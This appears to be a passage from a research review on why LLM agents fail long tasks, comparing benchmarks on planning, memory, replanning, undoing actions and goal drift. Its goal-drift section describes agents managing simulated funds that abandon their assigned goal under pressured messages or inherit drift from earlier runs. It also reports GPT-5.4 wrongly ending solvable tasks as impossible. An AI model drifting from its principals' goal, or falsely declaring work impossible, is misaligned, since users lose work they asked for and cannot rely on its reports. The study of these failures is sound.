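Three other studies of failed runs seem at first to conflict with these results. Wang and colleagues blame planning and memory. They measure a task's length by the fewest actions needed to complete it, and they built a benchmark called HORIZON by lengthening tasks, either inserting extra steps or joining several tasks together. GPT-5-mini could already solve the original web and operating-system tasks every time.

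GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 3,132 runs on HORIZON, of which 1,995 failed. On tasks with two simulated robot arms, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 7% on the longest. A model judge attributed the failures to seven causes. Planning errors accounted for 74.9% of failures on web tasks, 79.3% on database tasks and 94.9% on robot-arm tasks, but only 36.7% on operating-system tasks, where misunderstood instructions (25.9%), problems with the environment (17.3%) and memory limits (15.1%) were also common.

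Much of the difference from TRAVERSE comes from how each paper defines a planning error. HORIZON's definition includes choosing the wrong command or parameter while following a sound plan, which Rahman and colleagues would call an action fault. Their action and planning families together account for 69% of mistakes, close to HORIZON's figure for the web.

The robot tasks are an even clearer case. The agent had to write its entire plan before the simulator carried it out. Since it could not observe a problem and respond, almost any failure would look like a planning error. The 94.9% figure is therefore some evidence about how well agents write plans, but not about how well they revise them.

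The causes also varied by model. Memory limits accounted for 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures but 2.2% of Claude Sonnet 4's, so a single ranking of causes wouldn't fit both models.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that planning and memory problems become the main causes of failure as tasks get longer. The agents' success rates fall steeply with length, but the paper breaks down the causes of failure by domain and model rather than by length, so the breakdown doesn't show whether the mix of causes changes as tasks get longer.

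Memory and inherited errors look far more important in data analysis. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 68 long sessions averaging 33 requests each. A user might define active customers as those with at least 10 visits, later change the cutoff to 20, ask what would happen with 5, and then return to the original definition. The agent worked in a notebook that kept its code and results between requests. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48% of requests correctly, and average accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points from the first tenth of a session to the last.

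The researchers sorted the wrong answers using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They defined three types of error specific to long sessions:

- a cascade error, where the agent handles the current request correctly but relies on an earlier wrong result
- a state management error, where it uses, changes or restores the wrong version of the analysis
- a context memory error, where it fails to recall or use something from earlier in the session

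Together, these three error types accounted for 52% (GPT-5.4) to 69% (Kimi K2.6) of wrong answers. Cascade errors were the most common of the three and context memory errors the least. The remaining wrong answers came from errors in planning, coding or statistical reasoning, or from misread instructions.

Xu and colleagues count a cascade error for every answer that an earlier mistake makes wrong, so cascade errors are symptoms of other errors. Suppose an agent uses the wrong cutoff for active customers in its third answer, and 20 later answers depend on it. Their method would record one original error and 20 cascade errors, while HORIZON's would record one failed run and attribute it to a single cause. HORIZON has a category for accumulated errors, but it accounts for 0.1% of failures in operating-system tasks and none elsewhere.

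| Study | What receives a label | Treatment of planning | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Each wrong step | Separate from wrong commands | Action 45.1%, planning 24.0%, memory 1.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | Each failed run | Includes wrong commands | Planning 36.7% to 94.9%, depending on the domain |
| Xu and colleagues | Each wrong answer | Separate from inherited errors | Cascade, state and memory errors 52% to 69% together |

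The data-analysis results therefore count against planning as the main problem, but not clearly against reasoning in the broad sense, which includes maintaining beliefs such as which definition currently applies. Weak feedback may be part of the explanation here too, because the agent doesn't learn whether an answer was right before the next request arrives.

Xu and colleagues cleared the notebook's stored code and results once during each session, leaving the conversation intact. Accuracy afterwards rose slightly in sessions where the agent had otherwise done poorly or moderately well, and fell substantially where it had done well. They suggest that a reset removes corrupted results in bad sessions and useful ones in good sessions. This is plausible, but chance could produce a similar pattern, because an agent that does unusually badly or well in one run tends to score closer to its average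 in the next, even if nobody clears the notebook.

Failure to revise beliefs is most prominent in an older study, *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), in which agents had to discover hidden rules through experiments. In one environment, an agent moved around a grid to work out how five letters affected its score and energy. For example, one letter gave a point on every odd-numbered visit. The agent could submit its conclusions only once.

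They traced the failed runs to two root causes. One was a lack of basic abilities, such as logical reasoning, memory, planning or tool use. The other was what they call "in-context locking", in which an agent settles on an early assumption or habit and doesn't adapt. This is close to the failure that the bottleneck claim describes. But they group planning and memory together as basic abilities, so their results can't be used to compare planning with memory directly.

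Their statistical evidence for locking is that the model's word choices became more predictable as a run went on. An agent stuck on a bad idea would produce this pattern, but so would an agent that was becoming more certain as it learned the rules.

Luo and colleagues also argue that agents fail because of the length of the task rather than the difficulty of each rule. When they increased the number of hidden rules in the grid from one to five, GLM-4.5's score fell from 34.4% to 5.6%. But these are percentages of the maximum score, which rises by 20 points with each rule. The model scored 6.9 points with one rule and about 5.6 points with two, three, four or five.

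So as the task grew, the model still discovered about the same small amount, although there was more to find. It also got only about a third of the available points when there was just one rule, so we can't rule out that difficulty with individual rules is a large part of the problem.

Giving agents more time didn't reliably help either. On the grid, GLM-4.5's score peaked at 7.3 with 125 steps and fell to 6.6 with 150. Some agents stopped early when they were allowed to. In an environment about alien genetics, DeepSeek-V3's average fell from 71 tool calls to 12, but its score rose slightly, so stopping too soon probably doesn't explain its low score.

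### How reliable are the labels?

Researchers usually report agreement between two judges as Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

In TRAVERSE, agreement between the human annotators was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the first one was. To check how a model had sorted the mistakes into categories, Rahman and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, repeat the sorting. Agreement between the two models was 0.66 on the family of a mistake and 0.64 on whether it was a root fault, but only 0.30 on the exact category, so the researchers draw their conclusions from the families. Their claim that a flawed strategy is the most common single mistake needs particular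 caution because it concerns an exact category.

Even the better figures show only that the two models agree with each other. Both are Gemini models, so they may make the same mistakes about, for example, what counts as a symptom.

HORIZON's judge has a harder task, because it has to work out where a run failed as well as why. Agreement between two experts who labelled 40 failed runs had a kappa of 0.61, while agreement between the model and one human annotator had a kappa of 0.84. Forty runs is a small check for a method that then labelled almost 2,000. Leading models did badly at finding the first mistake in TRAVERSE, which is a reason to doubt a judge that has to find the failure itself. Xu and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they have a reference answer for every request and need a model only to explain the wrong answers. Human checks of those explanations gave a kappa of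 0.75.

Some disagreement about why an agent failed is probably unavoidable. In one of HORIZON's examples, an agent on a shopping site has to report the total of a cancelled order. It finds the total, $365.42, but leaves the page and later goes back to look for it again. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent had lost the figure from its working memory. In a very similar example, the agent finds the total and writes that it will report it after visiting the video games page. They attribute that failure to accumulated errors, but one could just as well call it bad planning.

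The largest gap in the TRAVERSE evidence is the 588 failed runs, about 43% of all failures, with no identifiable first mistake. By the study's definition, these are runs in which the annotators considered every step correct. Rahman and colleagues describe them as failures that built up gradually, but some of the agents may have made sensible choices on poor information or found the task too hard, and the annotators may have missed some mistakes.

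If reasoning and planning were behind 46% of first mistakes in the failed runs, as they were in all runs with a first mistake, they would have started between about 26% and 69% of all failures. The higher figure applies if they were also to blame for every failure without an identifiable first mistake.

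## When should an agent change its plan, and how well do current agents do it?

The agents that Rahman and colleagues studied usually carried on after their first mistake without correcting it. Making agents reconsider their plans more often could help, but reconsidering takes effort and can replace a good plan with a worse one.

### The cost of reconsidering

The philosopher Michael Bratman described this trade-off in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, where he argued that an intention is a kind of commitment. For example, a parent who intends to see the dentist on Thursday, rather than merely wanting to, has stopped considering other days and can arrange to leave work early. Because people have limited time and attention, they need intentions that are fairly stable, but not so stable that no new information could change them.

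In 1988 Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned this idea into a design for artificial agents. The agent's existing plans act as a filter, so it normally considers only options that fit them. Certain events override the filter and make the agent reconsider its plans. The school's email about closing early should be one of these events, unlike its newsletter.

Testing such designs required a world whose rate of change researchers could control. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) described a simulated robot moving around a grid on which targets appear and vanish unpredictably, with adjustable settings for both the robot and its environment. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified version to compare "bold" agents, which finished their current plan before reconsidering, with "cautious" agents, which reconsidered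 at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time rethinking plans that were still good. Cautious agents tended to do better when it changed quickly, because they dropped doomed plans sooner.

A rough calculation shows why the speed of change matters. Suppose an agent reconsiders every $m$ steps, each reconsideration costs as much effort as $c$ steps, and at each step there is a small chance $q$ that the plan stops working. When that happens, the agent wastes about half an interval before it finds out. The total waste per step is roughly

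$$\frac{c}{m} + \frac{qm}{2}$$

which is smallest when $m = \sqrt{2c/q}$. If reconsidering costs one step and plans fail at 2% of steps, the agent should reconsider about every 10 steps. If plans fail four times as often, it should reconsider every 5.

A language model may need to write only a paragraph between two actions to reconsider its plan, so $c$ is small and the formula favours reconsidering. But the formula leaves out any harm from reconsidering, and there is evidence that reconsidering can do harm.

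*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked six open-weight models to choose an agent's next action and then review their choice. When they reviewed it without a checklist of common errors, five of the six became less accurate, by 7 to 11 percentage points. When they reviewed complete plans written before any action, five of the six improved, by 3 to 7 points.

One likely reason is that the models started from very different levels. They got 60–79% of next actions right but only 9–31% of complete plans. Let $A$ be the initial accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that a review fixes, and $g$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The review changes accuracy by

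$$f(1-A) - gA$$

At 25% accuracy, a review helps if $f$ is more than a third of $g$, but at 75% accuracy $f$ has to be more than three times $g$. So a model that reviews everything with the same moderate skill will improve its bad plans but damage its good decisions. It would do better to review only when it has some sign that the plan has failed.

### What replanning involves

Suppose the agent has already booked the dentist for Thursday at three when it opens the school's email. To replan properly, it has to do five things:

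1. Detect the mismatch, which is that the email conflicts with the plan.
2. Find the assumption that failed, which is that the parent is free at three on Thursday.
3. Decide what to keep. The goal, the dentist and the list of openings all survive, but the time doesn't.
4. Build the new plan, such as an appointment on Friday.
5. Undo what can be undone, by cancelling Thursday's booking and deleting the calendar entry.

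An agent that does everything except the last step will leave the parent with two appointments. An agent that fails at the third step might start looking for a new dentist or lose track of the goal.

An agent might score low on a task with surprises because the task is too hard for it even without them, so a low score doesn't by itself show that the agent is bad at revising its plan. To separate revision from first-time planning, researchers need to compare an agent that learns something midway through a task with one that knows it from the start of an otherwise identical task. The difference between their scores measures how much having to revise hurts performance.

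Few experiments include this comparison. In the broken-tool cases in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, a tool returns an error and the model has to choose the next action. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests how models plan household tasks under constraints revealed only when a plan breaks them. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), from the same University of Illinois group, tests agents that have to search for their tools and can't rely on all of them. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) changes the user's instructions during a run.

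| Test | What the agent doesn't have to do | Does it separate revision from first-time planning? |
|---|---|---|
| *Agent Planning Benchmark*, broken tools | Find a substitute tool, or undo anything | Partly: the model continues a run that it didn't plan |
| *AdaPlanBench* | Detect the mismatch, find its cause, or undo anything | No |
| *PlanBench-XL* | Undo anything | Partly: the same tasks with and without faulty tools |
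| *Revisable by Design* | Detect the mismatch | Yes: one version of the agent knows the new instruction from the start |

### Noticing that something is wrong

*PlanBench-XL* tests agents on 327 retail queries, each requiring a chain of at least five tool calls. The agent can use 1,665 tools but sees only those its searches return, up to 30 at a time. The best of ten models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 77.1% of the queries correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered 51.9%.

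The researchers then replaced some of the necessary tools with faulty ones, always leaving at least one route to the answer. Some of the replacements returned an error message, some did a related but different job, and some returned a wrong value with no error message. In the paper's example of a wrong value, an agent asks for the status of a refund and gets "tuna".

Silent failures lowered accuracy the most in every model tested this way. After calling a tool that silently failed, agents used its false value in a later call 42.2% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 55.9%. Agents never passed an error message into a later call. Tools that did a related job caused little trouble, making up at most 3% of the replacement tools that agents called.

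If many of the false values were as odd as "tuna", agents were missing obvious evidence, which is a failure of the first step. The agents that Rahman and colleagues studied also missed most of their mistakes when nothing was visibly broken. Better feedback would help here, and so would having the agent compare each result with what it had expected.

### Working out what has failed

Even after a tool returned an error message, agents in *PlanBench-XL* sometimes searched for tools that needed the value the failed call should have returned. They had seen the call fail but planned as though it had worked. This is a failure of the second step, because they hadn't connected the error with the assumption it ruled out.

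It can also be hard to tell whether one action, the whole plan or the goal has failed. GPT-5.4 tended to conclude too early that a task was impossible. Excluding formatting failures, it ended 77.3% of its failed runs by saying it couldn't find the answer, although it had been told that every task had a solution. By contrast, Gemini 3.5 Flash was still searching at the end of 90.8% of its failed runs, and Llama 3.3 70B ended 81.7% of its failed runs with a wrong answer.

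Models also attempt tasks that really are impossible. Sun and colleagues included 400 of these among their 4,209 cases and measured how often each of 12 models refused:

| Model | Contradictory demands | Missing information | Missing tool | Missing image or video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 40% | 75% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 43% | 65% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 19% | 16% | 53% |

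GPT-5's refusals don't seem to come only from overcaution, because it also wrote correct plans for 74.5% of the solvable tasks. All three models were better at spotting contradictions in the request than at noticing missing information. To notice missing information, a model has to work out what the plan will need, while a contradiction is visible in the request itself.

These figures are for planning before a task starts. But an agent has to make the same judgement in the middle of a run, when it decides whether another plan could work or whether to stop and tell the user.

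### Finding another way

The better models usually switch tools when the error is obvious and an alternative is available. In the broken-tool cases, Sun and colleagues gave each model the record of a partly completed run, in which they had replaced the output of an important tool with an error and added an alternative tool. Gemini 3 Pro switched to the alternative in 78.0% of cases and GPT-5 in 76.3%. GPT-4o, an older model, switched in 42.3% and more often tried something else. Gemini 2.5 Flash retried the broken tool in 24.3% of cases.

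These rates may slightly understate the models' ability, because retrying is sometimes sensible and a tool other than the designated substitute might also work. But they also overstate it in one way, because the test stops after one action and doesn't measure whether the model could rebuild the remaining plan around the new tool.

*AdaPlanBench* tests the rebuilding more directly. The agent proposes a plan for one of 307 household tasks, such as getting the wrinkles out of a suit. If the plan uses an iron, the agent may learn that the house has no iron, or that the user is worried about tools that get very hot. It then keeps proposing new plans until one satisfies every constraint or it stops making progress. Model judges must also give the final plan at least 4 out of 5 on whether the tools are likely to be available, would work as described, and whether the plan would achieve the goal and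 is safe.

The main experiment used about 41 hidden constraints per task. These are results for six of the ten models:

| Model | Final plan met all constraints | Final plan also passed on quality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.6% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 85.3% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.2% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.2% | 34.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.7% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.4% | 14.4% |

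The models' final plans meet the constraints at similar rates but differ far more in quality. Gemini 3.1 Pro met the constraints slightly more often than GPT-5 but succeeded about half as often overall. Average scores were lowest for whether the plan would achieve the goal.

Forgetting explains only part of this. When the researchers repeated every known constraint to the model at each turn, the share of plans that met the constraints typically rose by 5 to 15 percentage points. But overall accuracy rose by less than 3 points for three of the four models tested. Most of the difficulty was in the fourth step, building a new plan that works.

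Feedback on quality caused a different problem. Models whose plans met every constraint but failed on quality were told which of the four standards they had missed, and could try again. Accuracy rose by around 10 points, but the share of plans that met the constraints fell by about 20 points for two proprietary models and 40 for two open-weight ones. That share had almost no room to rise, because the plans already met the constraints before revision. Still, a fall of this size is a clear failure of the third step, because the models broke things they had previously got right while fixing the newest complaint.

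*AdaPlanBench* doesn't show how much harder planning is when an agent learns the constraints one at a time instead of all at once. The researchers made the constraints by asking models for plans and then ruling out the tools those plans used, so the constraints rule out the obvious solutions first. An agent that knew from the start about the missing iron, the user's dislike of heat and 39 other restrictions might also struggle to get the wrinkles out of a suit.

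The same doubt applies to accuracy, which fell steadily as the average number of constraints rose from about 21 to 41 to 80, because more constraints also leave fewer solutions to find. Within a run, plans generally got worse from turn to turn. Some of this decline is probably a selection effect, because a run ends as soon as a plan meets all the constraints, so later turns contain a larger share of hard tasks.

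The most accurate models also ran into the most new constraints per turn, with correlations of about 0.9 across the ten models. Liu, Qian and colleagues suggest that these models come up with more varied plans after each setback, which would fit the idea that weaker models get stuck on variations of their first plan. But a detailed plan mentions more tools, so it tends to break more constraints and may also score better on quality.

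### Returning to a useful path

In *PlanBench-XL*, Liu, Lin and colleagues left agents only one route around an obstacle. GPT-5.4's accuracy was around 30% when that route was chosen without regard to length, but fell to 11.36% when it was the longest one. The researchers take this as evidence that agents struggle to replan over longer paths.

Some of that fall comes from the longer task rather than from replanning. Accuracy also declined on longer tasks when the researchers hadn't blocked any tools, and agents left with only the longest route have a longer task. To measure how much replanning itself lowers accuracy, the researchers would need a comparison group of agents that knew from the outset which tools were faulty.

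The researchers also looked at when failed runs stopped making progress, counting a tool call as progress if it produced a new value needed on some route to the answer. In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures without any blocking, the agent made some progress, then made a call that didn't help, and never made progress again. Across four models, the agent resumed making progress before failing in only 3.0% of failures.

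*PlanBench-XL* presents this 3.0% as a sign that agents rarely recover, but the figure covers only failed runs. An agent that went off course, recovered and answered correctly would count as a success and be left out. The share of partial recoveries among failures would therefore also be low if agents that got back on track nearly always went on to succeed.

Other figures are better evidence of poor decisions. Before 78.0% of the unhelpful calls in failed runs, the agent's searches had already found a valid tool that would have made progress. Memory might be the problem, since agents tended to pick tools from their most recent searches and the useful one had often appeared earlier. But in 42.5% of cases, a useful tool appeared again in recent results after the agent had gone off course, and failing to choose it then is harder to attribute to memory.

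Telling agents to keep going didn't help much either. Whenever an agent was about to stop with a wrong answer, the researchers told it to continue exploring, up to five times in a run. For most models this added less than 5 points to accuracy under blocking. Since the message came only after wrong answers, it was effectively a sign that something had gone wrong. The agents still had to identify the problem and find another route, which they mostly couldn't do. This fits Rahman and colleagues' finding that, within each kind of task, noticing a mistake made little difference to recovery.

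### Do better plans lead to better results?

This matters for long tasks only if a better plan improves the agent's results. Sun and colleagues tested this on 200 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench and 200 tool-use tasks from ToolSandbox. An agent wrote a plan, Gemini 3 Pro criticised it using the benchmark's list of planning errors, and the agent revised it once. For comparison, the agent carried out both the original and the revised plan.

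| Model on τ²-bench | Correct plans, before and after revision | Average reward, before and after revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0% → 65.5% | 0.56 → 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.5% → 62.5% | 0.58 → 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.0% → 83.5% | 0.62 → 0.69 |

Better plans led to better results in all three models, and also in ToolSandbox. But the share of correct plans rose by 30 to 40 percentage points, while the average reward rose by only 0.03 to 0.07. Even before the revision, the reward was higher than the share of correct plans would suggest, so agents often succeeded despite a flawed plan. They may have corrected it along the way, or the flaws may not have mattered much.

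The measured improvement in the plans may also be overstated, because the critic used the same error list as the benchmark that scored them. The small gain in reward may not come entirely from better reasoning, since the agent had help from a stronger model. The revision took place before the agent acted, so the experiment supports the value of a good first plan but doesn't show that agents can repair a plan during a run.

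### Undoing what the agent has done

The last step of replanning depends on more than the agent. An agent can be completely right about what to do next and still be unable to get there because of something it has already done. Zhai and colleagues analyse this for cases where the user changes the instructions during a run. They sort actions into four classes:

- idempotent actions, by which they mean those that change nothing outside the agent, such as reading an email
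- reversible actions, which have an exact inverse, such as creating a file
- compensable actions, which the agent can only make up for at some cost, such as booking a ticket with a cancellation fee
- irreversible actions, such as a payment that has gone through

An action that conflicts with the new instruction causes no loss if it belongs to the first class, and usually little if it belongs to the second. In the third class, some loss is unavoidable however well the agent plans. In the fourth, the agent can't fully satisfy the new instruction. Unlike the irreversible errors discussed earlier, these conflicts can arise even when the agent has made no mistake. For example, booking an indoor venue was correct until the user asked for an outdoor barbecue.

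From this they define a task's reversibility ratio,

$$\rho = \frac{\text{number of idempotent and reversible tools}}{\text{number of tools available}}$$

and claim that a run of $n$ steps will contain, on average, at least $(1-\rho)n$ actions with unavoidable costs. This doesn't follow, because the ratio counts the tools an agent has and not how often it uses them. Suppose half of an agent's tools are compensable or irreversible, but 90 of its 100 steps consist of reading files. It has taken at most 10 costly actions, where the formula gives 50. Even those 10 matter only if they conflict with the new instruction.

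A better measure would use the actions the agent has taken. The earlier formula for irreversible errors also works here if it counts irreversible steps that conflict with the new instruction. Suppose 5% of an agent's steps are irreversible and each of these has a 20% chance of conflicting with it. After 100 steps, the agent has a 37% chance of still being able to satisfy the instruction fully. Halving the share of irreversible steps raises this to 61%.

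Zhai and colleagues also propose a way to reduce avoidable waste. Their "Revision Absorber" goes back to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction, undoes or compensates for what it can, and plans again from there. They prove that, under certain assumptions, going back to this point wastes the least. But the proof covers only methods that discard everything after a single cut-off point. If an agent books a restaurant and then a hotel, and the user changes the restaurant, it would be less wasteful to keep the hotel if it is still suitable.

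They tested the method with DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model, using simulated tools for planning events, arranging travel and publishing reports. A model judge scored how well the result met the new instruction.

| Response to the new instruction | Quality (1 to 5) | Finished steps discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Known from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Revision Absorber | 3.07 | 0.78 |
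| Carry on with the new instruction added | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore the new instruction | 1.99 | 0 |

The first row shows how an agent does when it knows everything from the start, a comparison the other experiments lack. That agent still fell 1.2 points short of full marks. Learning the instruction late lowered the score by about a further 0.7 points with the Absorber, or 1.0 points if the agent simply carried on. As far as such a scale can be trusted, these agents lost more points to ordinary planning and execution than to having to revise their plans.

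Carrying on worked well when the user only added a requirement, scoring 3.63 to the Absorber's 3.60, but it scored 1.92 to the Absorber's 2.72 when the user narrowed the request. In one run, the agent switched from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue but left its old proposal in place. The agent failed at the fifth step, which matters only when the change conflicts with something the agent has already done.

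The Absorber's quality was statistically indistinguishable from that of starting again, and it discarded far fewer steps, though how many it discards depends on timing. In the barbecue run, the new instruction arrived right after the conflicting action, so the Absorber had to take back only one step. The average of 0.78 steps suggests that this was typical. The Absorber would have more to discard if users changed their minds later. It also used about 17% more tokens than starting again.

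A simpler precaution is to put off irreversible steps for as long as possible. An agent that arranges a whole trip before paying for any of it can change almost any part of the plan until it pays. This is close to Bratman's view that people do well to leave their plans partly open and fill in the details later. Waiting won't always work, because some commitments have to come early. Train tickets, for example, may sell out before the agent has settled the rest of the trip.

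## Do agents keep to their goal and check that they have understood it?

Replanning changes an agent's steps but not its goal, so it only helps an agent that has the right goal. Agents can go wrong about the goal in at least three ways.

Suppose again that a parent asks an agent to book a dentist's appointment this week. The agent could lose the goal after reading several emails about the family's budget and start looking for the cheapest dentist, even if that dentist has no openings until next month. It could misunderstand the goal from the start and book any appointment this week, whether or not the parent can attend. Or it could keep pursuing a subgoal that no longer serves the goal, such as comparing free afternoons after it has found a good one, while the dentist's openings fill up.

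The parent ends up without a usable appointment in each case. Repeating the request might help an agent that has lost the goal, but probably not one that misread the request.

### Losing the goal under pressure

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested agents for goal drift, a gradual departure from the assigned goal. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund. At each step, representing a quarter of a year, it received new share prices and could buy and sell. Its instructions were either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. The stocks fell into two groups, so an agent could pursue one goal only by neglecting the other.

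The researchers then put pressure on the agent. If its goal was to cut emissions, it might read that competitors were making more money, or get an email from an investor unhappy with the returns. Once it started to give in, it read articles praising the new direction. No message directly told it to change its goal.

To measure drift, they compared each run with one that had no such pressure. Let $\phi_b$ be the share of the available money that the agent puts into stocks that suit its goal when nobody disturbs it, and $\phi_e$ the share under pressure. The drift score is

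$$\max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

so an agent that goes from 80% to 60% scores 0.2.

All four models drifted when the prompt simply stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the stronger models, drifted most in the profit version. But most of the drift disappeared when the prompt described profit as the agent's "one and only goal" and included an instruction to ignore emissions. The equivalent prompt for emissions had the same effect.

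Some of the measured drift may be a reasonable reading of a vague instruction rather than a loss of the goal, since a clearer instruction was so effective at reducing it. A human manager who was told to maximise profits, and then got many alarming emails about pollution, might conclude that the fund's owners wanted some balance between the two. Arike and colleagues also found that messages worked best when they appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest.

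Newer models drift much less under this pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the profit version with an even more explicit prompt. GPT-4o mini still drifted, but GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no drift over 30 steps.

The newer models did worse when they had to take over from an agent that had already drifted. The researchers gave them the record of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had strayed from the profit goal, and let them continue for 10 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The "thinking" versions of Gemini and Claude, which write out their reasoning first, usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the profit goal.

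How much drift an agent inherits also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agents had to put insured patients first, but deaths and messages from the administration pushed them to treat the sickest first. Only Qwen3-235B still showed much drift after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is less likely to confuse agents than running a fund.

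### Keeping a subgoal too long

Arike and colleagues also tested whether agents can drop a subgoal once they have achieved it. The agent's final goal was to cut emissions, but its instructions were to pursue profit first, until the fund reached a certain size. It then had to notice that the fund had reached this size, buy low-emission stocks and sell the polluting ones.

In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, even when it had spent 64 steps pursuing profit. At worst, it left a few polluting stocks unsold. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 such steps. Agents were generally better at changing what they bought than at selling what they already held.

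The drift wasn't only due to the original goal being far back in the agent's context window. When the researchers replaced the whole profit phase with a meaningless message of the same length, drift was much lower in nearly every case.

They then kept the messages the agent had received but replaced its own past replies with random strings. The more random strings the agent saw, the higher its drift score. Arike and colleagues infer that agents drift mainly because they copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. They call the evidence suggestive, since most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant. The evidence has another problem, because an agent that copies gibberish can't trade at all. It gets a high drift score for breaking down rather than for continuing to pursue profit.

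Menon and colleagues reversed the order of the goals, so agents had to cut emissions first and then pursue profit. In the hardest version, GPT-4o mini worked through 32 steps of the first phase and 10 of the second before a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated drift within the next 10 steps. Most of the other models recognised the new goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but didn't sell the stocks already held.

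The researchers count this as goal drift because the prompt told the agents to use the whole budget, including money already invested in stocks. But it looks more like a failure to undo past actions, as when an agent switches to a barbecue and leaves the old dinner proposal in place. These agents knew the goal, and some acted on it with new money.

Writing out its reasoning sometimes helps an agent switch goals. In another test, the researchers changed the goal from profit to emissions by rewriting the system prompt halfway through a run. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently stuck to the old goal, while the thinking version was good at switching. But thinking didn't give Claude the same advantage when Claude took over from GPT-4o mini after a planned change of goal.

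An agent can also get stuck on a subgoal even when nobody has told it to spend a set time on it. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) describe a search agent that had to identify an actress to answer a question. Its first search found her, but the agent made three more searches about the same film instead of moving on. In a team of agents, one that checks answers can similarly get stuck rejecting answers that are already good enough.

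Shen and colleagues trained a second model, the supervisor, to watch the agent and intervene. The supervisor first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement about whether to step in, then reasons about what to do. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, this raised performance by 6.66 points with about one intervention per task. Intervening as often as possible raised the gain to 17.11 points. An untrained supervisor added only 1.84 points, and made results worse in a team of five agents.

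These gains show that outside supervision helps, but not how much of the problem was goal drift. During training, the researchers tried $G$ different interventions at a given point in a run and compared the average result $\bar{R}_j$ of each with the average result $b$ of leaving the agent alone. The supervisor learned to give priority to points where

$$q = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}|\bar{R}_j - b|$$

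was large. This measures how much an intervention changes the result, whatever the reason. A useful search term would count just as much as a reminder of the goal, and so would an intervention that did harm. A separate part of the training rewarded interventions that improved the result, but again for any reason.

### Games with no stated goal

In most tests, the agent is told its goal, so misunderstanding it is only one of many things that can go wrong. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks and competitions, released a test in which the agent must work out the goal as part of the task (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

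ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 original computer games, each with several levels. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. It is told to win, but not how the game works or what counts as winning. It has to explore, form hypotheses about the rules and the goal, and test them. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and kept only games that at least two of ten people could finish on their first encounter.

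The scoring rewards agents for learning quickly. If a human baseline player needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the agent needs $a$, the agent scores

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level, with a small bonus for beating the human. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth only a fifteenth of the total. An agent that finishes the first level in twice as many actions as the human, and then gets stuck, scores 1.7% for the game.

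When the benchmark came out, the best model did worse than that on average. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of the paper, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%.

### What went wrong in the games

*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation in May 2026, is based on 160 runs. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the benchmark and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%. The Foundation's staff wrote down a winning strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They describe three common errors.

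The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out how it fitted into the game. In one game, Opus found by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. But it never worked out that it should rotate the container the right way and then dip it to copy a target picture.

Models also mistook the games for ones they already knew. *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, an article on the news site The Decoder, quotes GPT-5.5 speculating that a game about key combinations "could be more like 'Breakout,'" an arcade game with a ball and a paddle.

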